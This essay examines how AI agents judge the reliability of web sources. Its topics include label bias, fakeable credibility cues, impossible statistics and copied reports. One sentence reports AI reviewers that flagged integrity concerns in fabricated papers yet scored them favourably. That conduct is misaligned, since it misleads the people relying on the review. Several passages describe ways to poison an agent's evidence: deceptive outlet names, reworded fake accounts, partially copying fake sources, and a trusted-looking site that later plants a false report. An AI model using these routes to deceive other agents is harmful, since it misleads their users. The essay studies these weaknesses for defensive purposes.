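Agents often choose which items a user sees, and a label can influence that choice without changing what the agent believes. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on articles about 3,855 news events. For each event, the model had to pick one of three articles, which came from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The researchers hid the outlets' names in some trials, and showed or swapped them in others. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and picked a right-leaning article more often when it carried one of those outlets' names. Instructing the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the skew, and sometimes increased it.

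Language models can give a genuine source less weight when its label takes an unfamiliar form. In another of Khan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the name, but in only 53% when given the handle @apfactcheck. An agent might undervalue a real port authority notice because it appears at an obscure address. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit the same weakness with deceptive names.

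In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) let 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers. All of them favoured some websites over others, even when the items met the same requirements and appeared in the same position. When one item met one requirement fewer than another and the agent picked only one of them, it typically picked the worse item 68% of the time if that item came from a favoured site and the better one came from a disfavoured site. It picked the worse item only 2% of the time if the better one came from the favoured site.

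Song and colleagues then hid the web addresses and site names. On average, favoured sites lost 5.8 points of their advantage, and disfavoured sites gained 5.9. So having no label can be better than having one the model disfavours, just as readers in Gallup's experiment trusted articles more without the outlet's name.

Part of the explanation is that models use the source to fill gaps in the text. When a shopping request set a price limit but a product listing gave no price, agents sometimes reasoned that a favoured retailer was usually cheap. Adding the same acceptable price to both listings weakened the preference in all five models that Song and colleagues tested. The same habit could affect how agents judge factual claims. If a known newspaper reported the warehouse fire without saying how it knew, an agent might assume that a reporter had checked. An unsigned page gives the agent no basis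 for that assumption, so it may judge the same gap in the evidence more accurately.

### What deployed assistants cite

Forced-choice tests show how a source label shifts a model's choice when everything else is equal. They don't show how often a working assistant relies on an untraceable page, because a search engine first selects the pages the assistant sees, and the assistant can search for more. Researchers can get a better estimate by auditing the sources that assistants cite.

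In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) questioned four assistants through their ordinary web pages in the second half of 2025. The questions covered 100 claims that fact-checkers had investigated, on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. Some prompts came from a user who wanted to check the claim, and others from one who already believed it. The researchers then looked up the credibility of each site the assistants cited.

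| Assistant | Credible citations | Non-credible citations | Chats citing disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |

These figures are more reassuring than the SMeL Test results, but they exclude sites with no credibility rating. The audit shows that assistants seldom cite sites with poor ratings, but it doesn't measure how often they rely on unrated ones. An obscure site like the one with the warehouse story would probably be excluded.

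The choice of claims also made the task easier. About 89% of the chats with GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site, but fact-checkers are unlikely to have covered a claim about a warehouse in Rotterdam. The results for local claims may be a better guide to such cases. Cited pages supported 83% of GPT-5's factual statements on local matters, but credible pages supported only 64%.

When GPT-5 switched to its slower "thinking" mode, 86% of its citations were to credible sites, compared with 70% otherwise. But it switched automatically, and in only 58 of 600 chats, so the questions in those chats may have had better sources available.

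Even a page on a well-rated site may have no human author. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines, then ran the pages they cited through a detector of AI-written text. Of the 19,154 pages the detector could classify, it labelled about 16% as AI-generated, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how pages get into AI answers. Such detectors make mistakes, so this is a rough estimate.

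A citation also doesn't show that the claim beside it came from the cited page. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined reports by research agents built on 14 models. Their links nearly always worked and usually led to relevant pages, but the pages might fail to support the specific claims nearly half the time. A buyer might read that the Rotterdam warehouse burned down, next to a link to the port authority, and learn only by opening it that the page doesn't mention a fire. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) also cautions against treating citations as a complete record of the pages an assistant retrieved, so an unsigned page could shape an answer without being cited.

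## How far an accurate look is evidence of accuracy

An agent that can't find out who wrote the warehouse page can still judge the text. It can check whether the story is consistent with itself and with what the agent already knows, and it can look at the detail, the stated method, the numbers and the style. Writers who know what happened tend to do well on all of these, but so do some writers who don't know.

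A cue of this kind should raise the agent's trust only if knowledgeable writers produce it more often than ignorant ones. Suppose that 80% of writers who know their subject explain how they found something out, and that only 10% of the others invent an explanation. If the agent first gave the source a 0.4 chance of being reliable, reading an explanation should raise that to 0.84. Now suppose a free writing tool raises the share of ignorant writers who give explanations from 10% to 70%. An explanation should then raise the agent's trust only to 0.43. A missing explanation should also lower trust less, to 0.31 instead of 0.13.

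*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) builds on the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory, in which a signal is informative because able people can send it more easily than less able people can. Similarly, a port worker who watched the fire can easily name the loading bay where it started, whereas an outsider would have to investigate or guess. So a good cue can take little effort to provide, as long as it would be hard for people who don't know the truth.

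### What each cue costs to fake

Fit with known facts is one of the easiest cues to fake, since a liar can look up the supplier's address and choose a believable accident. A bad fit is more useful to the agent. If the page wrongly put the warehouse in Antwerp, the agent would know that the writer hadn't even looked up the address.

A three-sentence story is easy to keep consistent. A long invented report with times, places and names has more room for contradictions, but a language model can now find and remove them. Collins and colleagues point out that reports that fit together are not necessarily more likely to be true. Good novels are consistent too, and an honest witness may get a time wrong. Consistency is very weak evidence that a report is true, although a contradiction does show that at least one statement is false.

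Specific detail is evidence of accuracy when someone who knew nothing would be unlikely to supply it, as the reliability formula showed. Finding the night supervisor's name once took a phone call, but may now take only a quick search. Readers can also like detail for reasons unrelated to truth. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people prefer longer explanations and ones with more causes, and how satisfying they find an explanation often has little to do with its accuracy. An agent should therefore consider who could have known each detail, not how many details there are.

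A writer can fake a method in one sentence. The page could claim that its writer compared satellite images from 2 and 4 March, even if the writer never looked at one. Such a sentence is much more useful if it tells the agent how to repeat the check. Even professional readers don't always give much weight to the substance of a method. In *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*, academics rated abstracts with a large sample only about 0.18 standard deviations higher than abstracts with a small one. Wording had a larger effect in *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, where participants rated abstracts 0.48 to 0.80 standard deviations higher when the statistical language left it unclear whether one thing caused another than when it stated a cause outright. Cautious wording may deserve some credit, since a weaker claim is easier to support, but a writer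 can use it without doing any research.

An exact figure is as easy to make up as a round one, so a claim that a fire destroyed 4,312 square metres can sound measured even if nobody measured the area. Precision can even count against a claim. If the writer says she judged the damage from the road, she could not have known the area to the nearest square metre.

Fluent style may be the weakest cue. In an experiment by Reber and Schwarz, described in *Processing of veracity cues*, people read statements in black or yellow ink on a white background. They judged the easily readable black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and the yellow ones at about chance. Style seems to have influenced older language models less. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) found that readability hardly predicted which passages convinced them. For most models,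 how closely a passage matched the question was a better predictor. A close match is no harder to fake than a readable style, because a writer can use the likely question as a heading.

### Plausibility counts only once

The agent already used the story's plausibility when it set its prior. It gave the fire a probability of 0.05 rather than something close to zero, partly because the supplier has a warehouse in Rotterdam. If it now trusts the page more because the story is plausible, it uses the same fact twice. With an initial trust of 0.4, the specific claim raised the agent's credence to 0.64. If it first raises its trust to 0.7 because the story sounds right, its credence rises to 0.86, although it has learned nothing new.

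This mistake is tempting because, in the Bayesian models, a plausible claim often *should* make its source look better. But the calculation already includes that improvement, so an agent that adds a bonus for plausibility counts it again. Other statements on the page are a different matter. If the page also lists three ship arrivals, and the agent confirms them in port records, it has learned something new about the writer. (It has learned less if the writer could have copied the arrivals from the same records.)

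Developers can look for excessive updates by recording a model's credence before and after it reads each piece of evidence. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, did this with hypotheses in biology, showing models up to 16 experimental results one at a time. They measured each change in log odds, which separates the effect of the evidence from the model's starting belief. Models tended to change their credences by more than the results justified. The study doesn't show that double counting was the cause, and its evidence came from real experiments instead of doubtful web pages. Models may find doubtful evidence even harder to weigh, since *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that a language model's confidence did not reflect how unreliable its evidence was.

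### When polished writing became cheap

Job applications show how quickly a cue can lose its value. On the website Freelancer.com, workers bid for coding jobs with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert found that before language models became common, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, when most bids were between $30 and $250. Tailored proposals reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted success, and employers would pay much less for it. In a simulation of the same market without informative proposals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

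Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site after April 2023, when it gave some members a tool that wrote a tailored letter with one click. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks from employers fell by 52%. It fell even for letters that workers wrote without the tool, probably because employers couldn't tell which letters those were. Employers seem to have relied more on workers' reputation scores instead, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. An agent reading an unsigned page can't do the same, because there is no named author whose reputation it could check.

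In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to reach a journal or conference if they showed no sign of AI assistance, but less likely to if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. The data end in June 2024, and publication is only a rough measure of quality. The researchers also had to infer AI use from the abstracts, so they may have misclassified many papers.

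An agent should not distrust a text just because a machine helped to write it. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examined 69,209 articles on health informatics and concluded that AI assistance isn't simply a mark of lower quality. The agent may also be unable to recognize such assistance. In *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025), four detectors flagged between 2 and 18 of 100 original abstracts as AI-written, and between 3 and 23 after ChatGPT had polished them. Detectors may do better with text that a model wrote from scratch, but a liar can use a model just for polishing.

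### Statistics that cannot be true

Pradhan and Goley tested whether language models can see past the appearance of rigour. Their models read workplace chats with four sources who disagreed about a number: a senior colleague, an outside institution, an in-house analyst and a third party. The chats were about the share of customers a company keeps, the return on an advertising campaign, or the prevalence of a disease in a county. After reading each chat, the model had to give its own estimate. The researchers varied how the analyst presented hers:

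- a bare estimate
- an estimate with a suitable method but no supporting statistics
- the same method with valid statistics
- the same method with impossible statistics
- an estimate with technical jargon that didn't suit the task
- the same jargon with statistics attached

They measured the model's reliance on the analyst with an index:

(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

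Suppose the others put customer retention at 45%, 48% and 45%, which averages 46%, and the analyst puts it at 75%. A model that answers 46% scores 0, one that answers 75% scores 1, and one that answers 60.5%, halfway between them, scores 0.5.

The retention chats also contain the clearest example of an impossible statistic. The analyst says she studied 2,400 accounts and found 75% retention, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. A confidence interval shows how far sampling error might have moved a result. For a sample of this size, the standard error is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400, or about 0.0088. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it should run from roughly 73.3% to 76.7%. The analyst's interval is nearly 60 times too narrow, and she would have needed about 8 million accounts to get it.

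The six models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. When the analyst disagreed with all three other sources, adding a suitable method and valid statistics to her bare estimate raised the index by an average of 0.445. Unsuitable jargon had very little effect. However, adding impossible statistics to the method raised the index about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

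The models often found the flaw when they saw the analyst's claim alone and were asked to review it. They identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of reviews. In the disease chats, the flaw was a correlation of 0.97, when measurement errors should have kept it below about 0.75. Five models caught this in 75% to 97% of reviews, but GPT-5.4 caught it in only 20%. In the advertising chats, the p-value was too small for the number of ways to divide 14 regions into two equal groups, and no model identified that flaw in more than 23% of reviews. These figures count only reviews that named the actual flaw, because every model also criticized something in every valid claim.

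Models were much less likely to object in the middle of a chat. In the retention chats, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of cases. When they did question it, they endorsed the analyst anyway about half to three-quarters of the time. Sonnet 4.5, for instance, called one interval suspicious but still gave the analyst's figure significant weight. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) describes a similar problem in peer review, where AI reviewers noticed integrity concerns in fabricated papers but still scored them favourably.

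The 74% average hides large differences between the subjects. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, averaged over chats with different amounts of agreement. In the retention chats, her share with Opus 4.5 was 60% when she gave only a method, 60% when she added statistics with an impossible interval and 72% when the statistics were valid. The pattern was almost the same with Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, so the impossible interval gained her practically no influence over these three models. But in the disease chats, all six models followed the analyst more with the impossible correlation than with the valid one. Most of them could spot that flaw in a review, so this is the best evidence that models fail to act on flaws they can detect. The advertising results are weaker evidence because the models rarely recognized the flaw under any conditions.

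### What the models register

Pradhan and Goley also examined Qwen and OLMo with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. They trained the probes on one subject and tested them on another. Probes for whether the analyst's method suited the task scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes for whether her statistics were possible scored 0.52 and 0.56. So both models seem to have a general representation of suitable methods, but the researchers found no such representation of impossible numbers.

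When the models were given the claims alone, the scores for impossible statistics rose to 0.87 and 0.88. The researchers take this as evidence that reading several sources together suppresses the signal. But these scores give full credit to a probe that is consistently wrong, and probes trained on the disease claims got the other subjects backwards. The models may therefore have had a separate signal for each kind of oddity rather than a general signal for impossible numbers. In OLMo, a probe trained and tested only on retention chats still detected the impossible interval almost perfectly, though it may have been responding to the unusual digits.

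In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the model's internal version of the analyst's description, then restored it one layer at a time to see where it affected the estimate. In Qwen, descriptions with impossible statistics had nearly the same effect as those with valid ones. This fits the results from the chats, but Qwen gave its estimates without any written reasoning, so the experiment can't show what happens when a model thinks at length.

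### Why asking for more care did not fix it

Pradhan and Goley told the models to evaluate all sources critically, which had no meaningful effect. They then told them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent and, in a separate test, gave them a checklist of the kinds of flaw that appeared in the experiment. The reliance index changed as follows in chats where the analyst disagreed with everyone else.

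| Model | Told to verify: impossible statistics | Told to verify: valid statistics | Checklist: impossible statistics | Checklist: valid statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.45 | −0.30 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.04 | −0.04 | +0.12 | +0.24 |
| OLMo 3.1 | −0.19 | −0.16 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
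| GPT-5.4 | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.22 | −0.04 |

For all the models except Opus 4.5, the instruction to verify lowered trust in valid statistics about as much as in impossible ones. An agent with this instruction would be less gullible, but it would also reject good evidence.

Pradhan and Goley say the same of the checklist, but their numbers look more encouraging. In all six models, the checklist widened the gap between reliance on valid statistics and reliance on impossible ones. GPT-5.4 followed the analyst much less when her statistics were impossible, and barely less when they were valid. The checklist still had serious drawbacks. Sonnet 4.5 relied much less on valid evidence, and Qwen and OLMo relied more on impossible statistics than before. It also isn't a realistic defence, because the researchers wrote it knowing which flaws they had planted.

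### Equations and brain scans

Scientific-looking details can also make work seem better than it is. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate two research abstracts from 0 to 100, after adding a sentence with an irrelevant equation to one of them. The equation raised ratings by an average of 4.7 points. Graduates in humanities and social science gave the abstract with the equation 6.6 extra points, while graduates in mathematics, science and technology gave it 1.3 points less, which was not a significant difference. Experience of reading research didn't reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

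Irrelevant neuroscience can also make explanations more satisfying. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study by Weisberg and colleagues in which a mention of brain circuitry made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students but not to experts. A later analysis of 60 experiments found a mild effect among laypeople. In their own online study of 430 people, Väth and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. But in their classroom experiment, 887 students gave their highest ratings to good explanations without it.

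Like the experts, the models in Pradhan and Goley's chats rarely changed their estimates because of unsuitable jargon, but they handled impossible numbers differently. Most of the models could recognize the impossible correlation when they reviewed it alone, so they mainly needed to use what they already knew. A humanities graduate may be unable to tell that an equation is meaningless, and more knowledge might have helped. The comparison is rough because the people rated quality or satisfaction, while the models had to produce an estimate.

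### From a workplace chat to an unsigned page

All the speakers in these chats were identifiable, which limits what the study can show about the warehouse page. A model can reasonably assume that a colleague who describes an analysis did it, because she would be in trouble if she hadn't. The writer of an unsigned page may have invented the analysis along with the numbers, so relying on a stated method is harder to justify there. But the study doesn't show whether models would rely on it less. A missing name might make them more cautious, or it might leave them with little to go on except the method.

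The speaker's standing hardly mattered in the chats. Presenting the senior colleague as an equal made almost no difference to the index, and disclosing conflicts of interest raised it by only 0.018. These results don't show that content would matter just as much with no speaker at all, because the study only compared identifiable colleagues with each other. Some of the supposed conflicts also sounded more like credentials, such as one epidemiologist's disclosure that she had presented her model at a conference.

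Every chat also contained other estimates, while an agent may have only one page about the fire. A better test would put the same valid and impossible statistics on web pages with a byline, with no byline, and with a notice that the source is unknown. It could show each page alone and alongside others.

Until someone runs that test, an agent can check numerical claims separately from the surrounding text, since models found more of the flaws that way. It should do a specific calculation instead of asking for a general review, because the reviewers in the study criticized every valid claim too. For example, if the warehouse page says that the fire destroyed 9,000 square metres, the agent can look up the building's floor area. A figure larger than the building would be a good reason to doubt the writer, but a figure that fits would be only weak evidence of accuracy, because the writer could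 have looked up the floor area too.

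## When repetition counts as confirmation

After checking the text of the warehouse page, an agent will usually look for another report of the fire. Suppose a search turns up two more unsigned pages stating that the supplier's Rotterdam warehouse burned down on 3 March. These pages confirm the first only to the extent that their errors are independent, meaning that an error in one page doesn't make the same error more likely in the others.

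### Three pages, or one page three times

Once the agent allowed for a planter who might have invented the fire, the first page had a likelihood ratio of 6.74 and raised the agent's credence from 0.05 to 0.26. If three writers found out about the fire separately, the agent can multiply their three ratios to get about 306. This raises the odds from 1:19 to about 16:1, and the credence to 0.94.

If the second and third pages are copies of the first, they would match it whether or not there was a fire. So each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, and credence stays at 0.26.

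The two cases differ in their evidence lineage, which is the path from an original observation to the report the agent reads. Three independent pages might go back to a neighbour, a lorry driver and a firefighter, while three copies go back to one unknown writer. A signed report often includes part of its lineage, for example by crediting the fire service, but unsigned pages often include none, so the agent may see identical text in both cases.

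If an agent can't tell which case it is in, a credence halfway between 0.26 and 0.94 is usually too high. Suppose the later pages are either exact copies of the first or fully independent of it. The agent's final credence then depends on how likely it thought copying was before it read them, as follows.

| Initial chance of copying | Credence in the fire after three matching pages |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.94 |
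| 1% | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.29 |
| 100% | 0.26 |

Even a 10% chance of copying removes most of the benefit, because copying makes false reports much more likely to agree. If there was no fire, each independent page has a 6.1% chance of reporting one, so all three would do so only about 2 times in 10,000. If the pages were copied from one source, a single false report would be enough to produce all three, and the agent would see them agree about 6 times in 100.

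Even accounts that weren't copied from one another can share a source, so their agreement doesn't necessarily confirm a claim. A rival bidder, for example, could invent a fire, write three different accounts of it, and post them on three sites.

### Reports that share part of their origin

Many reports are neither copies nor fully independent. Suppose three port workers each heard about the fire from the same foreman. If their accounts agree, the agent can be surer of what the foreman said, because the workers are unlikely to have misheard him in the same way, but he may still have been wrong.

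In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much such reports are worth in a simple case. Each source sends three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report is right 65% of the time. They varied the correlation between the reports' errors from 0 (independent reports) to 1 (exact copies). At each correlation, three agreeing reports from one source are worth the following number of independent reports.

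| Correlation | Value of three agreeing reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1 |

A common rule for avoiding double counting is to count each source only once, but this discards useful evidence unless the reports are exact copies. Shao and colleagues gave models the reports and told them exactly how the reports had been generated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol combined the evidence almost perfectly without further help. When the researchers told them to use only the first report from each source, both models complied, and their answers got worse in cases where all the reports were independent. Claude Haiku 5.5, by contrast, had been treating three exact copies as about 2.9 separate reports, and the same instruction improved its answers on copies. A developer would therefore need to test the rule on each model. An agent on the open web also has a harder task,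 because nobody tells it how the reports are correlated.

People can share errors without talking to each other, for instance because they learned the same faulty method. In Madsen and colleagues' stock market experiment, three economists predicted a crash one after another, and participants' average belief in the crash rose from 0.29 to 0.65. The participants then imagined that all three economists had studied at the same school and used the same models. Belief fell to 0.55 if the school had an excellent reputation and to 0.32 if it had a bad one. The drop for the bad school partly reflects doubts about the economists' competence, so the drop for the excellent school is a better measure of how much people discount for a shared background.

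AI agents can share a background too. Kawada and Kellis found that models accept a wrong answer more readily when it is the kind of mistake they tend to make themselves. If the vetting agent and its helper run on the same model, the helper may misread a page just as the vetting agent would, and the vetting agent will then find the error convincing.

### Signs of copying

When an agent can't tell where several pages got a claim, it can look for signs that one page was copied from another. Shared errors are among the best signs. If three pages misspell a street name in the same way, the address probably came from one source, whereas three writers could easily have found the correct address separately.

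Identical wording is also strong evidence. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles for overlapping runs of five words, and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because their sample contained only about 28% of the collection and many matching articles were missing from it. They then classified 150 of the matching pairs:

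- 52 were the same news-agency story.
- 40 came from papers with the same owner.
- 22 were licensed content, such as syndicated columns.
- 8 reproduced a press release or statement.
- 1 was an article republished by an aggregator.
- 27 were false matches, caused by shared text such as login notices.

Most of this copying is ordinary newsroom practice and gives no reason to suspect deceit, but an agent that counted every outlet as an independent source would still be far too confident in the claim.

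This kind of search fails when the text has been reworded. The method found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded, and it failed equally with two other models. Metales and colleagues therefore checked how many of the people, places and organizations in a later report were missing from the earlier one, since independent reporters usually find something new. This separated the models' rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but it recognized only 17% of real articles that drew on the same source as another, and a liar can add invented names to make a copy look independent.

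Genuine dates can help show who copied whom, because a page can't copy something that didn't yet exist. Several pages that appear within an hour of each other may share a source, or they may be independent reports of a real fire. Links are easier to interpret. If two of the warehouse pages link to the third, or all three link to the same forum post, the agent should treat them as one report until it finds something that the linked page doesn't contain. A lack of links shows little, since many copiers don't credit their source.

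### Estimating accuracy and copying together

In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) built an algorithm based on shared errors. They illustrate it with five sources that disagree about where five computer scientists work.

| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
| Source 2 | Berkeley | MSR | MSR | AT&T | Google |
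| Source 3 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| Source 4 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| Source 5 | MS | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |

Only source 1 is right about everyone. Sources 4 and 5 copied source 3, with some changes, so a majority vote gives the wrong answer for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy.

The algorithm compares every pair of sources and starts from the prior odds that one copied from the other. It then adjusts the odds for each item that both sources cover. Let *ε* be the chance that an independent source is wrong, *n* the number of possible wrong answers, and *c* the share of its data that a copier copies. With the settings Dong and colleagues used in their main test (*ε* = 0.2, *n* = 100 and *c* = 0.8), the adjustments are:

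- A shared true answer multiplies the odds of copying by (1 − *ε* + *cε*)/(1 − *ε*), which is 1.2.
- A shared false answer multiplies them by (*cn* + *ε* − *cε*)/*ε*, which is about 400.
- A disagreement multiplies them by 1 − *c*, which is 0.2.

Shared errors matter so much because there is only one way to be right but there are many ways to be wrong. However, the algorithm can't spot a shared error until it knows which answers are false, and it can't work that out by voting until it knows who copied. It gets round this by estimating both repeatedly:

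1. It gives every source the same initial accuracy, which is 0.8 in the example.
2. For each pair of sources, it estimates the chance that one copied the other and in which direction. If a source is much more accurate on the shared items than overall, or much less, it is probably the copier.
3. It adds up the support for each answer. A source with accuracy *A* contributes ln(*nA*/(1 − *A*)), multiplied by the chance that it didn't copy the answer.
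4. It converts the support into probabilities, and sets each source's new accuracy to the average probability of its answers.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the accuracies settle, then picks the answer with the most support for each item.

For Carey, the false answer BEA leads the true answer UCI in the first round, by 2.0 to 1.61. Source 1's estimated accuracy then rises, which gives its answers more weight, and UCI overtakes BEA in the fourth round. The algorithm eventually finds the correct answer for all five researchers and estimates source 1's accuracy at 0.97 and source 3's at 0.40.

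Dong and colleagues also tested the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about who wrote a book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple majority vote got 71% of the author lists right. This rose to 79% when they accounted only for accuracy, 83% when they accounted only for copying, and 87% when they accounted for both.

The method needs sources that cover many of the same items, and few do. Of about 385,000 pairs of bookstores, only 2,916 had at least ten books in common. Three pages about one fire share only one item, so the algorithm could infer almost nothing about them unless the same sites had also reported dozens of other port incidents. The algorithm can also fail to settle if each new guess about who copied whom keeps changing which answers look true. It stops when it detects this oscillation.

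Liars can exploit it too. One simulation tested how many fake sources it took to make a single false answer win against 25 other sources. A thousand fakes that copied everything from one another failed. But when the fakes copied only half their data and filled in the rest at random, they looked independent, and six were enough. Four were enough when the fake they copied from was right about everything else. Someone planting a false claim could similarly run an accurate port news site for a year before reporting a fire that never happened.

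### Models that count copies as witnesses

Schuster and colleagues found that models switched to a less trusted source when its table appeared twice. Metales and colleagues tested whether repetition also makes models accept a claim that nothing contradicts. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each was true. When the models saw no report of a claim, they almost never accepted it. When they saw reports from invented outlets, they accepted the following shares of the claims.

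| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two smaller models treated copies as confirmation even when a note told them not to. Llama seems to have responded to the number of outlets, since it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake. Since the note made the three copies equivalent to one report, Gemini should have accepted about as many claims as it did with a single report, but it accepted none and called 90% of them false. When "Unsure" was also an option, it chose that every time, which is much more sensible.

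A model may also correctly identify that two reports share an origin and still count them as independent evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real medical papers, because one clinical trial often produces several. In one case, the evidence for a migraine drug came from a trial called STRIVE. In all ten attempts, GPT-5.5 correctly identified a paper on another trial as independent and a later STRIVE paper as not independent. But when it assessed the evidence in separate conversations, it counted the later STRIVE paper as independent confirmation all five times. It did the same for an asthma drug and a kidney drug. Three sets of papers are too few to show how common the error is, but they do show that asking a model whether papers share an origin doesn't reveal whether it uses the answer when it assesses evidence.

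### Recognizing the better source and using it

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) measured this gap in 13 models, using 500 invented scenarios. Each scenario concerns a fact such as which cabinet holds a binder. Observers record what they saw, and messengers, called relays, pass the records on without adding anything. The model must then choose between two answers.

In one test, two observers disagreed. One had been right in seven of eight earlier cases, and the other in four. The researchers swapped these records, kept everything else the same, and measured how much the model's choices changed. Scores ranged from 0 points for a model that ignored the records to 100 for one that always followed the better record. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model which observer had the better record.

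Two further tests measured how sensitive the models were to whether reports were independent. The first compared reports from separate observations with reports from a shared one, and also varied the observers' records and the clarity of the evidence. The second always used two messengers and varied only whether they passed on the same observation or two separate ones. Six of the models scored as follows on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

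| Model | Recognized the better record | Effect of swapping records (points) | Effect of independence, first test (points) | Effect of independence, second test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 35.0 |
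| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 42.3 |

All six models almost always correctly identified the observer with the better record, but the effect of the records on their choices ranged from none to a complete reversal. In two of the three Qwen models the researchers retested, restating the relevant facts increased that effect.

The two independence tests sometimes give different results for the same model. Independence seemed not to affect GPT-6 Sol's choices in the first test, probably only because the model relied so heavily on the observers' records. Improving both observers' records moved its choices by 94.3 points, which left little for independence to change.

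GPT-5.4 came closest to treating a repeated report as no new evidence. Its choices moved by 2.7 points when one messenger repeated a report and by another 1.3 when a second messenger passed on the same observation, compared with 75.0 when the second messenger brought a separate observation. Claude Opus 4.7's choices moved by 17.3 points for the repetition and another 9.7 for the extra messenger, which together equal the 27.0 points for a separate observation.

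These figures measure sensitivity rather than accuracy, because the test has no correct answer while the observers' disagreement is unresolved. A larger effect is therefore not automatically better. Ignoring the observers' records completely is hard to defend, although a model might have relied on something else, such as an earlier trusted record in the scenario. When the researchers added a trusted record that settled the question, all six models answered correctly at least 96% of the time.

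### Familiar claims and flooded searches

Repetition can persuade people even when they aren't counting sources. In the illusory truth effect, people judge a statement more likely to be true if they have seen it before, whether or not it is true. A common explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign that the statement is true. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive bias in language models, cites a meta-analysis in which the average effect was half a standard deviation, and notes that the effect occurs even with statements people know to be false.

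Language models may have a similar bias. According to *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), Griffin and colleagues found in 2023 that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 rated repeated statements as more true, but not as more interesting or important. That model is now obsolete, and newer ones may respond differently.

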